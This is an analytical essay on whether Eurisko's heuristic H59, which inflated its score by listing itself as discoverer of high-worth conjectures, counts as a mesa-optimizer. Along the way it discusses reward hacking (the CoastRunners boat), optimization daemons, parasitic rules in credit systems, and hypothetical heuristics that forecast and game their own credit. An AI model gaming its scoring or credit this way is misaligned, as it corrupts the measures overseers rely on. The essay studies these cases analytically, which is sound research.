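# When does a self-crediting heuristic count as a mesa-optimizer?

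## Optimizers, objectives and credit assignment

A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer produced by another optimizer. AI safety researchers coined the word in 2019 with neural networks in mind, but a good test of the concept is a much smaller thing, a rule inside a learning program that raises its own score by taking credit for what other rules did. The best-known example is H59, a rule in Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, an early AI program that wrote and rated its own rules of thumb. The question is whether such a rule is optimizing for its score or the program just kept a rule that happened to score well.

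### Optimized for, and optimizing

Ordinary speech blurs the difference between what a system was optimized to do and what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) illustrates the difference with a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but it doesn't search through different ways of sitting on a bottle and compare them. The search happened earlier, when a designer went through possible lids and settled on one that worked.

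A route planner, by contrast, holds a map, generates candidate routes, computes a travel time for each and returns the quickest. That makes it an optimizer in the 2019 sense, meaning a system that internally searches a space of options for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Here the options are routes and the objective is a short travel time.

A printed sheet of the planner's directions contains the same turns but does no search. On a normal morning, a driver with the sheet and a driver with the planner arrive at the same time, and nobody watching the cars could tell which driver had the planner. Hubinger and colleagues therefore define an optimizer by its internal structure rather than its behaviour.

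The bottle cap example is older than their paper. Abram Demski came up with it in conversation, and Daniel Filan used it in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* as a counterexample to the definition that a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity would be much lower if the system were missing or did something random. A bottle cap meets this definition. One could object that "rigid object of a certain shape" describes the cap more simply than "optimizer" does, so Filan added a second example, his liver. Without it he would earn nothing, and it is hard to imagine what else the liver could do that would make him much richer. By this definition his liver is optimizing his bank balance, which seems wrong. Filan concluded that a good definition has to refer to the details of the algorithm a system runs. In a later review of the post, he wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody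 had yet developed a definition that would let people identify an optimizer from its mechanism.

### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

In machine learning, a training process plays the designer's role. Hubinger and colleagues call this process the *base optimizer*. It is usually gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numerical parameters in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the network's error. The *base objective* is the criterion the base optimizer actually uses to select an algorithm. The result is the *learned algorithm*, which may or may not optimize anything. For example, a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs generally does no searching of its own; its low error comes from training. If a learned algorithm does search, it is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the objective it uses in that search is its *mesa-objective*. Programmers specify the base objective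 but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective led to good results during training.

A system's *behavioural objective* is the objective it appears to pursue, judged from its behaviour alone. Every system has one, though it may be trivial. The bottle cap's behavioural objective, for example, is to behave like a bottle cap. So an observer can truthfully describe a self-crediting rule as acting to raise its score whether or not the rule has a mesa-objective.

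The standard illustration is evolution. To a first approximation, natural selection favours organisms by inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes an organism leaves, including copies passed on through relatives. Most of the organisms it produces are not optimizers themselves. A plant grows toward light because plants that did so left more offspring, and it weighs no alternatives. Humans do weigh alternatives, using objectives of their own. Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* points out that no human being had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century, so humans can hardly have ranked their plans by it. They ranked them by things like food, sex and standing, which used to go together with fitness until contraception allowed people to have sex without having children. On this picture, evolution is a base optimizer, human brains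 are mesa-optimizers, and a decision not to have children scores well on the brain's objective but badly on evolution's.

In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison with evolution an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but say they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*, an essay that starts from the paper's own definition, urges people to be substantially more careful about using evolution as a model for the development of AI. One difficulty is that the definition requires an objective represented inside the system, whereas natural selection works through which organisms reproduce, without storing or consulting a fitness function. Eurisko fits better here because it kept an explicit number for the value of each of its rules.

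### Who gets the credit

A base optimizer needs some way to use results to decide what to change. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski describes a learner whose strategy consists of interacting pieces and who must improve it using feedback on how well the whole is doing. One version of the problem is assigning credit across time, and the other is assigning it across the strategy's parts.

*Temporal* credit assignment means working out which earlier decisions led to a later result. A chess program that wins at move 40, for example, may have won because of move 12. *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) gives temporal-difference learning as the standard method. The program estimates its prospects in each position, and after every move it shifts the estimate for the earlier position toward the estimate for the later one. Over many games, wins affect the estimates for earlier and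 earlier positions, back toward the decision that mattered.

*Structural* credit assignment is the problem of working out which part of the program helped, such as which rule in a rule base or which connection in a network. For neural networks the standard method is backpropagation, which works back layer by layer from the error at the output, computing for each parameter how much the error would change if that parameter changed slightly. A program made of rules has no such calculus, so its designer has to invent a procedure, here called the *credit rule*, that turns results into scores for the rules.

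Any practical credit rule measures something easier than contribution. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) treat credit as the estimated influence of an action on an outcome, and report that the field has no agreed mathematical definition of it. They illustrate the difficulty with a toy problem in which an agent chooses between two actions at every step, but only the first choice determines whether the episode ends with a reward of 1 or 0.

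Take an agent that has made the right first choice. A common measure of an action is its *action value* $q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Ignoring any discount for delay, every later action now has a value of 1, the same as the choice that decided everything, although none of the later ones made any difference. A second measure, the *advantage*, subtracts the value of the state itself:

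$$A(s,a) = q(s,a) - v(s)$$

The later actions then correctly get $1 - 1 = 0$. If the agent picks its first action by coin toss, the starting state is worth 0.5, so the good first action gets $+0.5$ and the bad one $-0.5$. Both measures favor the same winning actions, but they assign credit for the win differently. An agent that only needs to win can use either, which is one reason the difference is easy to overlook.

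A rule's real contribution is hard to measure because it depends on what would have happened without the rule. Measuring it would require running the program again without that rule and, since rules work in combination, without various sets of other rules too. Twenty rules give more than a million combinations. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a similar trade-off. Causal influence is a reliable guide but notoriously hard to learn from experience, while action values are easier to learn but reflect only a statistical association between actions and outcomes. Designers therefore use what the program can easily record, such as which rules were active before a success, which rule triggered which, or what name appears in the "discoverer" field.

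Any of these can differ from a part's actual contribution, which lets the part collect credit it hasn't earned. Demski recounts an early case from the 1970s, when John Holland began work on learning systems made of small rules. A rule that produced a good output received a reward and passed some of it back to the rule that had activated it. The system proved vulnerable to what Demski calls parasites, rules that accumulated reward by activating useful rules while adding nothing themselves.

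A self-crediting rule need not search for anything. If variation happens to produce a rule that fires just before useful rules do, it receives credit and survives. It may consist only of a fixed condition and a fixed action. The base optimizer did the search that found the loophole. But a rule that modelled the credit system and looked for ways to gain credit would leave much the same record of credit, so the unearned credit alone does not distinguish the two.

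### The boat that did not finish the race

A whole system can also exploit the same gap between a measure and its purpose. This is usually called *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the measure without achieving what it was meant to capture. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The researchers wanted it to finish the race. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and they assumed the points would reflect racing well. The program found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to their reappearance. Its average score was 20 percent above that of human players, even though it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track.

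The boat's reported behaviour doesn't establish that the network had points as a goal. The same behaviour fits a network that has learned a reflex ("in the lagoon, keep turning") as well as one that works out which manoeuvre will bring in the most points. Reward hacking is a relation between a system's conduct, a measure and somebody's intention, so identifying it doesn't show whether the system is running an internal search.

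### From "daemons" to mesa-optimizers

The idea that an optimizing process might produce something with its own aims predates the term "mesa-optimizer". On 31 December 2003 Wei Dai posted a message to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, asking why humans don't faithfully serve their genes. Dai's *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment* reproduces it. He argued that genes influence brains through hardwired desires and through philosophies, learned in childhood, that justify having children. Birth control let people bypass the desires, and fast-spreading ideas were weakening the philosophies. He expected a superintelligence to bypass its own hardwired constraints just as easily. Dai says that the post went mostly unnoticed and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group working on AI alignment, probably reinvented the idea around 2016.

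That reinvention used the word "daemon". *Optimization daemons*, an article on the explanatory writing site Arbital, proposed that heavy optimization pressure on a system can turn it into an optimizer, a "daemon" of the process that made it. LessWrong Wiki's page of the same name dates the article to "probably" 2016. In this sense, humans are daemons of natural selection. The article also imagines an advanced AI that optimizes one of its own internal systems so hard that a daemon arises there and takes over, seeking something that had once correlated with the amount of available memory. This resembles the self-crediting rule in that the trouble starts in one part of the system and concerns an internal resource.

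Arbital listed conditions under which daemons should not arise, and two of them are relevant to small rules. The pressure may be too weak to produce a daemon, or the space of possible solutions may be so restricted that it contains none, no matter how hard it is searched. A sufficiently simple rule language might be unable to express an optimizer.

Jessica Taylor wrote two further posts on daemons at MIRI in February 2017. In their 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues set out to replace the term, which they thought could be misleading because it came from discussions of humans and evolution and had anthropomorphic connotations. They coined "mesa-optimizer" as a counterpart to "meta-optimizer", glossing *mesa* as Greek for "below" (it actually means "inside"). They also changed the concept, so that a mesa-optimizer in deep learning is the whole trained network, if the network runs a search,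 rather than an agent that emerges somewhere inside it. LessWrong's *Mesa-Optimization* lists "inner optimizer" as another earlier name, which remains useful as a looser term for any optimizer that arises inside another one or as its product.

### What changes when conditions change

Unlike a fixed rule, an optimizer can find a new way to reach its objective when conditions change. Printed directions and a route planner are equally good on a normal morning. If a bridge closes, a driver following the printed directions ends up at a barrier, while a planner with data on the closure returns another route.

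This is useful if the objective is the right one. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that could learn the wrong one. It is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards throughout training. If the agent learned the second objective and was then put in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it would still navigate skilfully, but to the red objects instead of the doors.

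For a rule that credits itself, the equivalent of the closed bridge is a repair in which the programmer notices the inflated score and stops counting the field where the rule enters its name. A fixed rule would keep entering its name there but gain no credit. A rule that searched for ways to raise its score might find another field to use, but only if its search space included other fields.

The contrast is less clean than the bridge suggests, for two reasons. First, Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will show coherent objectives, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. Second, the base optimizer usually keeps running. After the repair, it may generate and keep a different rule that exploits a different weakness. The programmer would then see one loophole close and another open, much as if a single rule had adapted. To tell these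 cases apart, one has to know whether the new trick came from a search carried out by the rule or from the larger program's continued trial and error over rules.

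## The recorded case: heuristic H59 in Eurisko

H59 arose in Eurisko, a program Lenat built to overcome the limits of his earlier one, AM. AM started from elementary set theory and explored mathematics using *heuristics*, rules of thumb for deciding what to study next and how to vary it. It could form new concepts but not new heuristics, and Lenat came to think this was why it eventually stalled. *EURISKO* (1983) describes how the new program treated heuristics as another subject to explore.

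### Units, agendas and Worth

Eurisko stored knowledge as *units*, named records with labelled fields called *slots*. Set union, each weapon in a war game, each heuristic and each kind of slot had its own unit. A heuristic's slots held code that tested whether the heuristic applied and code that acted if it did. Because heuristics had the same format as everything else, a heuristic that edited concepts could also edit heuristics, including itself.

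In Lenat's first attempts, each heuristic had one "If" slot and one "Then" slot. Some of these slots were more than a page long, and automatic edits to them nearly always produced junk. He then spread the code over many specialized slots. As the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, the same editing operations began to produce heuristics that worked.

The program ran in three nested loops, each of which selected something, executed it and did a post-mortem. The outer loop chose a topic, such as games or number theory, and stayed with it for minutes or occasionally days of computing time. Each topic had an *agenda*, a list of tasks with numerical priorities and reasons for doing them. The middle loop took the top task, checked that its reasons still held and gathered the heuristics that might help. The inner loop ran those heuristics until all had finished or time ran out. In the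 post-mortem, Eurisko recorded how long the work had taken and what new units had come out of it. A failed task usually went back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might make it succeed next time.

Lenat gives one full example of heuristics producing heuristics. H12 had succeeded many times, which triggered a heuristic for generalizing any operation with a good record. Eurisko copied H12, changing an AND in its conditions to OR. The copy was flagged as potentially relevant much more often than H12 but was never truly relevant more often, so Eurisko deleted it. It then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, such as one against ever replacing AND with OR in a condition. Most of these were too sweeping, so the program gave each only some chance of being followed and recorded how it performed. Two survived, one in altered form.

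The records included two scores, both from 0 to 1000. *Worth* measured how useful a thing was in its own domain, and *MyWorth* measured how useful Eurisko had found the unit that represented it. The energy gun, a weapon in the spaceship war game Traveller, began with 500 on both. Its Worth fell to 100 because ships could carry enough armour to make the gun harmless, and ships that relied on it kept losing. Its MyWorth fell only to 400, after Eurisko spent some time looking for analogies between the gun and other weapons and found little. For a heuristic, the two scores measure much the same thing, since its domain is the program's own work. Lenat gives H59's score as its Worth. He lists things that affected MyWorth, such as wasted computing time and the number of fruitful modifications, but gives no formula for updating either score.

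Lenat also judged Eurisko's heuristics himself while it was designing fleets for the 1981 Traveller tournament, which it won. He went through its results every morning, deleting heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarding those he understood and liked. If Eurisko was a base optimizer, this selection made Lenat part of it. He credited the win about 60 percent to himself and 40 percent to Eurisko.

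### How the program recorded credit

Lenat (1981) saved the printed output of a run that began at 1:28 in the morning on 20 March. Each task in it has a priority, a unit and slot to work on, reasons, and a list headed "CreditTo". The heuristic H1 looks for operations that usually fail but occasionally do very well, and proposes specialized versions of them. Early in the run, Eurisko applied H1 to H1. More than four-fifths of H1's results were trash, so it qualified, and it added a task to specialize H1, with a priority of 703 and "H1" in the credit list. H3 then picked one of H1's slots at random for editing, and the credit list for the next task was "H3 H1".

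This produced five edited copies of H1. When Eurisko later returned to H1, all five ran alongside the original, and each proposed more work on H1 and named a heuristic to credit.

| Copy | What the edit changed | Heuristic it credited |
|---|---|---|
| H1-1 | its short description | H1-1 |
| H1-2 | the code that proposes tasks | H1 |
| H1-3 | the code that records and scores conjectures | H1-3 |
| H1-4 | the level of detail at which it prints a message | H1-4 |
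| H1-5 | the test for whether it might apply | H1-5 |

H1-2 proposed tasks that were credited to its parent, apparently because of an accident in copying. A heuristic's task-proposing code contained the name to credit as text. When Eurisko copied a heuristic, it evidently replaced that name everywhere except in the piece of code it had just edited. Later in the run, another edit produced a copy of H1 whose code credited H1-2. Random edits were therefore already causing one heuristic to get credit for another's proposals months before the tournament.

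The scoring of new conjectures was just as exposed. When H1 made a conjecture about an operation $f$, its own code set the conjecture's Worth to roughly

$$W_{\text{conjecture}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{nearness}(p,\,0.1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(W_{H1} + W_f\right)\right]$$

where $p$ is the share of $f$'s results that turned out well, and the first term rewards operations that succeed about a tenth of the time. A heuristic's Worth therefore fed into the Worth of whatever it conjectured. It also helped to set the priority of the tasks that H1 proposed. The edit that made H1-3 replaced H1 by H1-2 in this formula. Another edit made a copy that stored the result in a slot called Worth-2, a variant of Worth that Eurisko had created earlier in the run. Most such edits probably did nothing useful for anyone. But Eurisko had a lot of places to try them: a trace that Lenat (1981) saved four days later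 counts 57 kinds of slot.

Being credited could also get a heuristic deleted. H2, a heuristic with the short description "Kill a concept that leads to lots of garbage", ran after a task had created new units. It checked the creditors of those units and deleted any whose earlier products had all proved useless and whose Worth was 175 or less. A heuristic that credited itself with everything would thus have risked being deleted for other heuristics' failures.

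In the same run, H1's Worth rose from 705 at one task to 707 eight tasks later, and nothing Eurisko printed in between explains the increase. During those tasks, the program was making new units from work credited to H1. It may have been giving productive heuristics a small reward, but the run doesn't establish this.

### H59 and the repair

Lenat reports that H59 was one of the first heuristics Eurisko synthesized and that it quickly reached a Worth of 999. He was excited but at first couldn't see what it was doing that was so good. After monitoring it carefully, he found that whenever a new conjecture had high worth, "this rule put its own name down as one of the discoverers!"

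H59 credited itself only with successes. If H2 or something like it was still running, H59 would have gotten the benefits of being on credit lists with little of the risk.

Lenat found this kind of manipulation particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, which would have included any safeguard he added. He had opened up the control code in the hope that the program would improve it, but its changes there always caused bugs. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

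Lenat says the heuristics could have reached the safeguards, but he doesn't report that H59 or any other heuristic tampered with one. People who read this as a story about a rule that fought its programmer go further than his account does. He also doesn't describe what happened to H59 after the repair, so the repair can't serve as the closed-bridge test of whether a rule finds a new route to its score.

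It is also unclear how the repair worked. As Lenat describes it, H59 wrote a name in a field and changed no code, so making some code read-only would not have stopped it. The protected layer must have done something more, perhaps checking which heuristics could write to that field or computing credit itself. Either would prevent heuristics from controlling the rule that scored them, a more general fix than deleting one bad heuristic.

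Right after discussing H59, Lenat describes a second "bug", which he found even stranger. During an experiment that he calls daring but ill-advised, Eurisko produced a heuristic to the effect that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and the program should eliminate them. Eurisko happened to pick that heuristic, itself machine-made, as one of the first to eliminate, and the problem went away.

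H59 looks selfish and the other heuristic looks suicidal, perhaps only because of how each affected its own chances of staying in the program. Eurisko could produce both kinds, but heuristics that help themselves tend to last long enough for a programmer to notice their high scores, while those that harm themselves disappear. We know of the suicidal one only because Lenat thought it was funny enough to write down.

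### How far to trust the account

Lenat describes H59 in six sentences of a 38-page paper, without giving its code, a trace of it running or a date. It is also unclear which slot H59 wrote to. Eurisko's MyCreator slot recorded whoever first made a unit, but putting a name down as "one of" the discoverers sounds more like adding to a list, as with CreditTo.

H59's name also suggests that it was handwritten, yet Lenat says explicitly that Eurisko synthesized it. In the trace of 20 March, the copies that Eurisko made have names like H1-1, while the heuristics it started with have plain numbers, such as H7. H61, H62 and H63, which Lenat added himself for the war game, also have plain numbers. He may have changed the convention or renamed H59 once it became interesting. The question is minor, but either the code or a trace would settle it.

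Later retellings often call H59 "mutated" or "parasitic", but Lenat uses neither word for it. "Mutated" is a reasonable guess, given how Eurisko edited H1, but the program also wrote heuristics by drawing lessons from failures, as it did after the bad copy of H12. "Parasitic" fits insofar as H59 gained credit without contributing, like the rules in Holland's system. Whether H59 reduced other heuristics' credit depends on how Eurisko shared credit among several discoverers, which Lenat doesn't explain. His own style encourages the livelier retellings, as when he describes a result as surprising "to the author, though not to EURISKO". It would be a mistake to read that remark as a finding about the program.

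Doubts about Lenat's reports go back to AM. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that his published descriptions of AM did not match how the program worked, which made its achievements hard to assess. *Some Documents on Am and Eurisko* attributes part of the trouble to Lenat's informal pseudocode, which led to misunderstandings among his critics. Lenat and Brown replied in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM's power came from its many heuristics and that it was ultimately limited by its inability to discover new ones.

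Lenat had already made a bigger concession in the 1983 paper. AM was searching through short pieces of Lisp, the programming language it was written in, and these often happen to define useful mathematics. He wrote that this made AM's success look much more like a fluke. Kenneth Haase, who built a successor to Eurisko called Cyrano, added that a discovery program needs to be able to use the concepts it forms to form more.

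These arguments are mostly about how much the programs discovered and why. Ritchie and Hanna's complaint is the one that matters for H59, because it concerns Lenat's descriptions of mechanisms, and we have only his description of this one. But H59 was an embarrassing bug, and Lenat had little reason to invent it. The March traces also support the background to his story. They show that credit was a list of names, that heuristics wrote those names themselves, and that Eurisko edited the code that did the writing. Something close to what he describes probably did happen, but it is much less certain that his one-sentence summary captures everything H59 did.

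For decades nobody outside could check this, because Lenat kept the source code to himself and later said that he had no copy. White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, describes how it came to light in November 2023, after Lenat's death. In his thesis, Lenat had invited readers to "steal" AM and named the files to take. A search for those file names led to SAILDART, an archive of old Stanford computer files, where his directories had been password-protected while he was alive. The archive held both AM and Eurisko. Eurisko now runs under Medley, a modern version of the Lisp system it was written for, and seveno4 gives instructions for starting it in *EURISKO*.

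That makes it possible to run the program many times and count how often a self-crediting heuristic appears and how high its Worth gets. These runs wouldn't recreate H59 itself, since Eurisko chose many of its edits at random and Lenat intervened by hand. The program also kept changing (the traces are from March 1981, and Lenat entered the energy gun that June), so a recovered version may lack the credit rule that H59 exploited. Still, if self-crediting heuristics appeared regularly without Lenat's intervention, it would be hard to argue that H59 needed any foresight.

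### What made H59, what kept it and what it did

Eurisko's other heuristics made H59, possibly with help from Lenat. They varied existing heuristics, wrote new ones, tested them and dropped the failures. This was the base optimizer's search, and any skill in finding the loophole may have come from that search rather than from H59.

H59 stayed in Eurisko because of its score, called Worth. This score could rise each time H59 put its name on a valuable conjecture. A high Worth protected a heuristic from deletion by rules like H2, and Eurisko preferred heuristics with higher Worth, other things being equal. This process would have worked the same way whether or not H59 represented its own Worth.

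As Lenat describes it, H59 checked whether a new conjecture had high worth and, if so, added its own name to it. He mentions no step in which H59 looked up its own Worth, predicted how adding its name would change that Worth, or compared adding its name with other ways of gaining credit. Whether such a simple rule could be an optimizer depends on the definition, but a version that weighed several ways of gaining credit would have needed code to do so, and there is no sign of any in Lenat's account.

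## Applying the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer to H59

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies or something similar for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A mesa-optimizer must also be the product of a base optimizer. A search found no published work that applies these criteria to H59, so the reasoning here relies only on the wording of the 2019 paper and Lenat's six sentences.

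Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and give this as one reason it would be hard to tell whether a particular model is a mesa-optimizer. Their criteria are still enough to decide clear cases, and H59, as Lenat describes it, is a fairly clear one.

### One clause at a time

The requirement that a base optimizer produced it is the easiest for H59 to meet, since Lenat says that Eurisko synthesized it. The same requirement probably excludes some of Eurisko's other rules. Several of these were general search methods, including generate-and-test, which produces candidates and checks each one, and hill climbing, which makes small changes and keeps the improvements. Such a rule is an optimizer while it runs, but Lenat seems to have put these rules in himself, which would make them optimizers by design rather than mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues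 say the same of TreeQN, a learning agent whose designers built planning into it.

Heuristics in Eurisko created and judged other heuristics, whereas gradient descent stays outside the network it trains. H59 was therefore a product of the base optimizer and, once it started altering the records of who discovered what, also a small part of it. Eurisko's training also had no end point, but Hubinger and colleagues describe a learned algorithm whose output no longer depends on the base objective once training is over. When Filan raised a version of this worry in an interview for the podcast AXRP, Hubinger replied that a system in continual training still has to act on each new input before any correction can arrive, so its behavior depends on its earlier training. Likewise, H59's response to a new conjecture came from its code at that moment, whatever Eurisko did to it afterwards.

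H59 has difficulty meeting the requirement of an internal search. Choosing between outputs doesn't make a system an optimizer. A classifier of cats and dogs does that, typically by computing a number for each label and returning the label with the larger one, and it isn't an optimizer. H59 could be said to have chosen between adding its name to each new conjecture and leaving the conjecture alone, but it did so with a single test for high worth, which is even less than the classifier does.

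A better objection is that H59 went through conjectures and picked out the ones that scored high, which sounds a lot like the definition. The conjectures would be the search space, and Worth, which Eurisko stored explicitly, would be the objective. But the search spaces that Hubinger and colleagues list consist of things the system might do or produce, whereas the conjectures were H59's inputs, produced by other heuristics. Even if we count this as a search, its objective is the Worth of the *conjecture*, so H59's mesa-objective would be to find valuable conjectures, which is about as harmless an objective as a heuristic in Eurisko could have. To show that H59 pursued its own score, we would need to find a place where it ranked its options by that score.

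Eurisko stored H59's own Worth as a number, presumably in a slot of H59's own unit, so the score was literally an explicit representation inside H59, but that doesn't make it an objective function. The number 999 recorded how well H59 was doing, while an objective function would score each thing H59 could do next so that H59 could compare them. H59 would also have to use the representation, and storing a score doesn't guarantee that. Hubinger and colleagues define the mesa-objective as the criterion by which the mesa-optimizer selects among possible outputs.

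### What H59's behaviour can and cannot show

H59 certainly had a behavioural objective. Hubinger and colleagues formally define this as the objective that perfect *inverse reinforcement learning* would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning works backward from an agent's behaviour to a reward function that would make that behaviour sensible, and doing this perfectly is an idealization. For a system that isn't an optimizer, the correct reward function may be trivial, giving 1 to whatever the system actually does and 0 to anything else.

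"Raise your own Worth" is more informative than that and describes H59's effect well, but it also suggests actions that, as far as we know, H59 didn't take. A heuristic with this objective and the ability to edit its own unit might have written 1000 into its Worth slot. H59 reached 999 by adding its name to conjectures, and Lenat mentions nothing more direct. This is weak evidence against the objective, because an optimizer with a short list of options might never consider editing the slot. But a narrower objective, such as having its name on good conjectures, fits the reported behaviour at least as well, and so does the empty objective.

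In the AXRP interview, Hubinger complains that behavioural definitions make it hard to estimate how likely training is to produce an optimizer, because that likelihood depends partly on how simple the optimizer's internals are. He doesn't claim that the definitions are wrong.

### A part or the whole

Hubinger and colleagues caution against reading "mesa-optimizer" as "subsystem" or "subagent". It would therefore be a mistake to call H59 a mesa-optimizer just because it was a selfish rule inside a larger program.

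The warning leaves open whether H59 could qualify on other grounds. It is about deep learning, where gradient descent adjusts all the parameters of one network to improve its performance, so the network is the obvious thing to examine. For Eurisko, we have to work out what the base optimizer was selecting.

*The Credit Assignment Problem* describes a split among researchers who built learning systems out of small rules. "Michigan-style" systems, which followed Holland's original plan, give credit to individual rules. "Pittsburgh-style" systems judge a whole set of rules by its overall performance, so the learned algorithm is the rule set. A rule like H59 would gain nothing in a Pittsburgh-style system by adding its name to other rules' work, because individual rules receive no credit there.

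Eurisko was much closer to the Michigan style. It gave each heuristic its own Worth, preferred heuristics with higher Worth when other things were equal, and deleted bad ones individually. Lenat does not describe the program choosing the best of several competing rule bases. On this reading, each heuristic is a separate learned algorithm, so H59 counts as a mesa-optimizer only if it passes the search test by itself, which it doesn't.

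One could also argue that the learned algorithm was the whole rule base, since heuristics did little alone and Lenat cared about what they achieved together. H59 would then be a bad entry in the rule base's records, and the wrong kind of thing to be a mesa-optimizer, just as a single circuit in a network would be. There is a good case that the rule base itself was an optimizer. When it designed fleets for the Traveller tournament, it generated altered fleets, simulated battles between them and applied lessons from the winners to the next designs. Lenat had supplied the starting fleet, many of the ways of altering it and 146 units describing the game, so he had designed much of this search. But heuristics that Eurisko derived from the battles steered later alterations, so the search was also partly learned.

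Wikipedia's article on mesa-optimization is more permissive. It allows a subcomponent of a broader system to count as a mesa-optimizer if it is "sufficiently dynamic and goal-directed", which would make H59 a candidate on either reading of Eurisko. The article's main illustration is a beehive, which gathers resources and defends itself as a unit although natural selection favours reproductive fitness at the level of genes. This is an odd illustration because the hive is many parts acting as one whole, while H59 is a part that benefits while harming the whole. The article's example of business executives who pursue strategies against their shareholders' interests is closer to H59. "Goal-directed" can also describe behaviour alone, so a reader could count H59 as a mesa-optimizer without asking how it chose what to do. It is reasonable to consider the parts of a program like Eurisko, but this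 doesn't replace the search requirement.

### Four versions of the heuristic

Lenat describes one heuristic, which the table lists alongside three invented ones that exploit the same weakness in different ways. Only the threshold version matches his description, although he gives no figure for "high worth".

| Version | What it does | What it needs to read or store |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Adds its name to every new conjecture | Nothing beyond the conjecture |
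| Threshold | Adds its name if the conjecture's Worth is above, say, 800 | The conjecture's Worth |
| Trial-and-error | Makes an edit, waits, and keeps the edit only if its own Worth has gone up | Its own Worth before and after, and a way to undo the edit |
| Forecasting | Predicts its own Worth after each of several edits and makes the most promising one | A model of how Eurisko assigns credit |

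The unconditional version is a reflex. It would sign bad conjectures along with good ones, and so risk deletion by a heuristic like H2.

The threshold version avoids most of that risk, and an observer might well call it smarter, but it fails the search requirement just as the unconditional version does. It is more selective only because it makes one comparison, and if the cut-off is well placed, that is because Eurisko happened to generate and keep a heuristic with a good one. The heuristic does not compare its expected score with what it would get if the cut-off were 700 or if it wrote its name somewhere else.

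The verdict changes for the trial-and-error version. It generates candidates from the space of edits it can make, and keeps or rejects each one according to the heuristic's own Worth. If Eurisko produced such a heuristic and we treat heuristics as separate learned algorithms, it is a mesa-optimizer whose mesa-objective is its own Worth.

One might object that this search isn't internal, because the trials take place in Eurisko's shared records and Eurisko computes the score. But Hubinger and colleagues count machine-learning algorithms as optimizers, and those also work by trying out settings and measuring the results. What has to be inside the heuristic is the procedure that proposes edits, compares scores and decides what to keep. If other heuristics did the proposing, and Eurisko deleted the variants that scored badly, the record of edits and scores might look much the same, but the search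 would belong to the base optimizer. (Definitions that distinguish searching from steering by feedback could classify this version differently.)

The definition doesn't require the search to work well, either. The trial-and-error version would have its own credit assignment problem, since its Worth could rise for reasons unrelated to its latest edit. If it had just made a pointless edit, it would have counted an unexplained rise like H1's in the March run as a success and kept the edit. It could easily end up with a lower Worth than the threshold version, which spends no time on experiments. A heuristic's score, whether high or mediocre, therefore doesn't show whether it is a mesa-optimizer.

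The forecasting version is the clearest case because it works like a route planner. Suppose it predicts that adding its name to a conjecture would gain it 3 points, that raising the conjecture's Worth would gain it 1, and that putting its name on every credit list in the program would get it deleted. It would then add its name to the conjecture, and from outside it would look exactly like the threshold version. The forecasting and trial-and-error versions get the same verdict, but the forecasting version could cause more harm because it can avoid an edit that would get it deleted without ever having made it, whereas a heuristic that learns only by trying can't learn from such an edit.

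Even then we would need to read the code to find out what the mesa-objective was. The forecasting version might rank edits by its predicted Worth, or by the number of good conjectures that would carry its name. As long as names bring Worth, both rankings favour the same edits. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, when nothing else can turn the lamp on. A system that maximizes button presses and a system that maximizes lamplight would both press the button as often as they could. The two versions of the forecasting heuristic would behave differently once Lenat stopped counting the discoverer field. A heuristic that ranked edits by Worth, and had an accurate model of the new arrangement, would stop signing conjectures and turn to other edits, while one that ranked them by names would keep signing even though this no longer raised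 its Worth.

### Would Eurisko have produced a version that searches?

Eurisko's language could evidently express a search, since one of its rules was already hill climbing. But Lenat reports that few of the general search methods produced a useful result, so their Worths were fairly low, and that devising a specific heuristic for a new situation was usually more efficient than spending time on a very general one. These rules searched for discoveries, not credit, so their record isn't direct evidence of how a credit-seeking search would have fared. It does show that Eurisko's scoring didn't reward generality for its own sake.

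Hubinger and colleagues have a toy model that helps explain why. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Suppose the base optimizer has $P$ bits to spend, and the environment contains $N$ different situations, each requiring its own policy. Building a learned algorithm that can do $x$ bits of search for itself costs $f(x)$. The remaining $P - f(x)$ bits go into tuning fixed responses and have to cover all $N$ situations, while the learned algorithm can apply its full $x$ bits to whichever situation it is in. The best amount of internal search is then

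$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right]$$

Suppose $P = 100$ bits, and building an internal search that supplies 10 bits of optimization in each situation uses 40 of those bits. With one situation, fixed responses get 100 bits of optimization and the searching design gets $60 + 10 = 70$. With 20 situations, fixed responses get 5 bits each and the searching design gets $3 + 10 = 13$. The two designs are equal at four situations.

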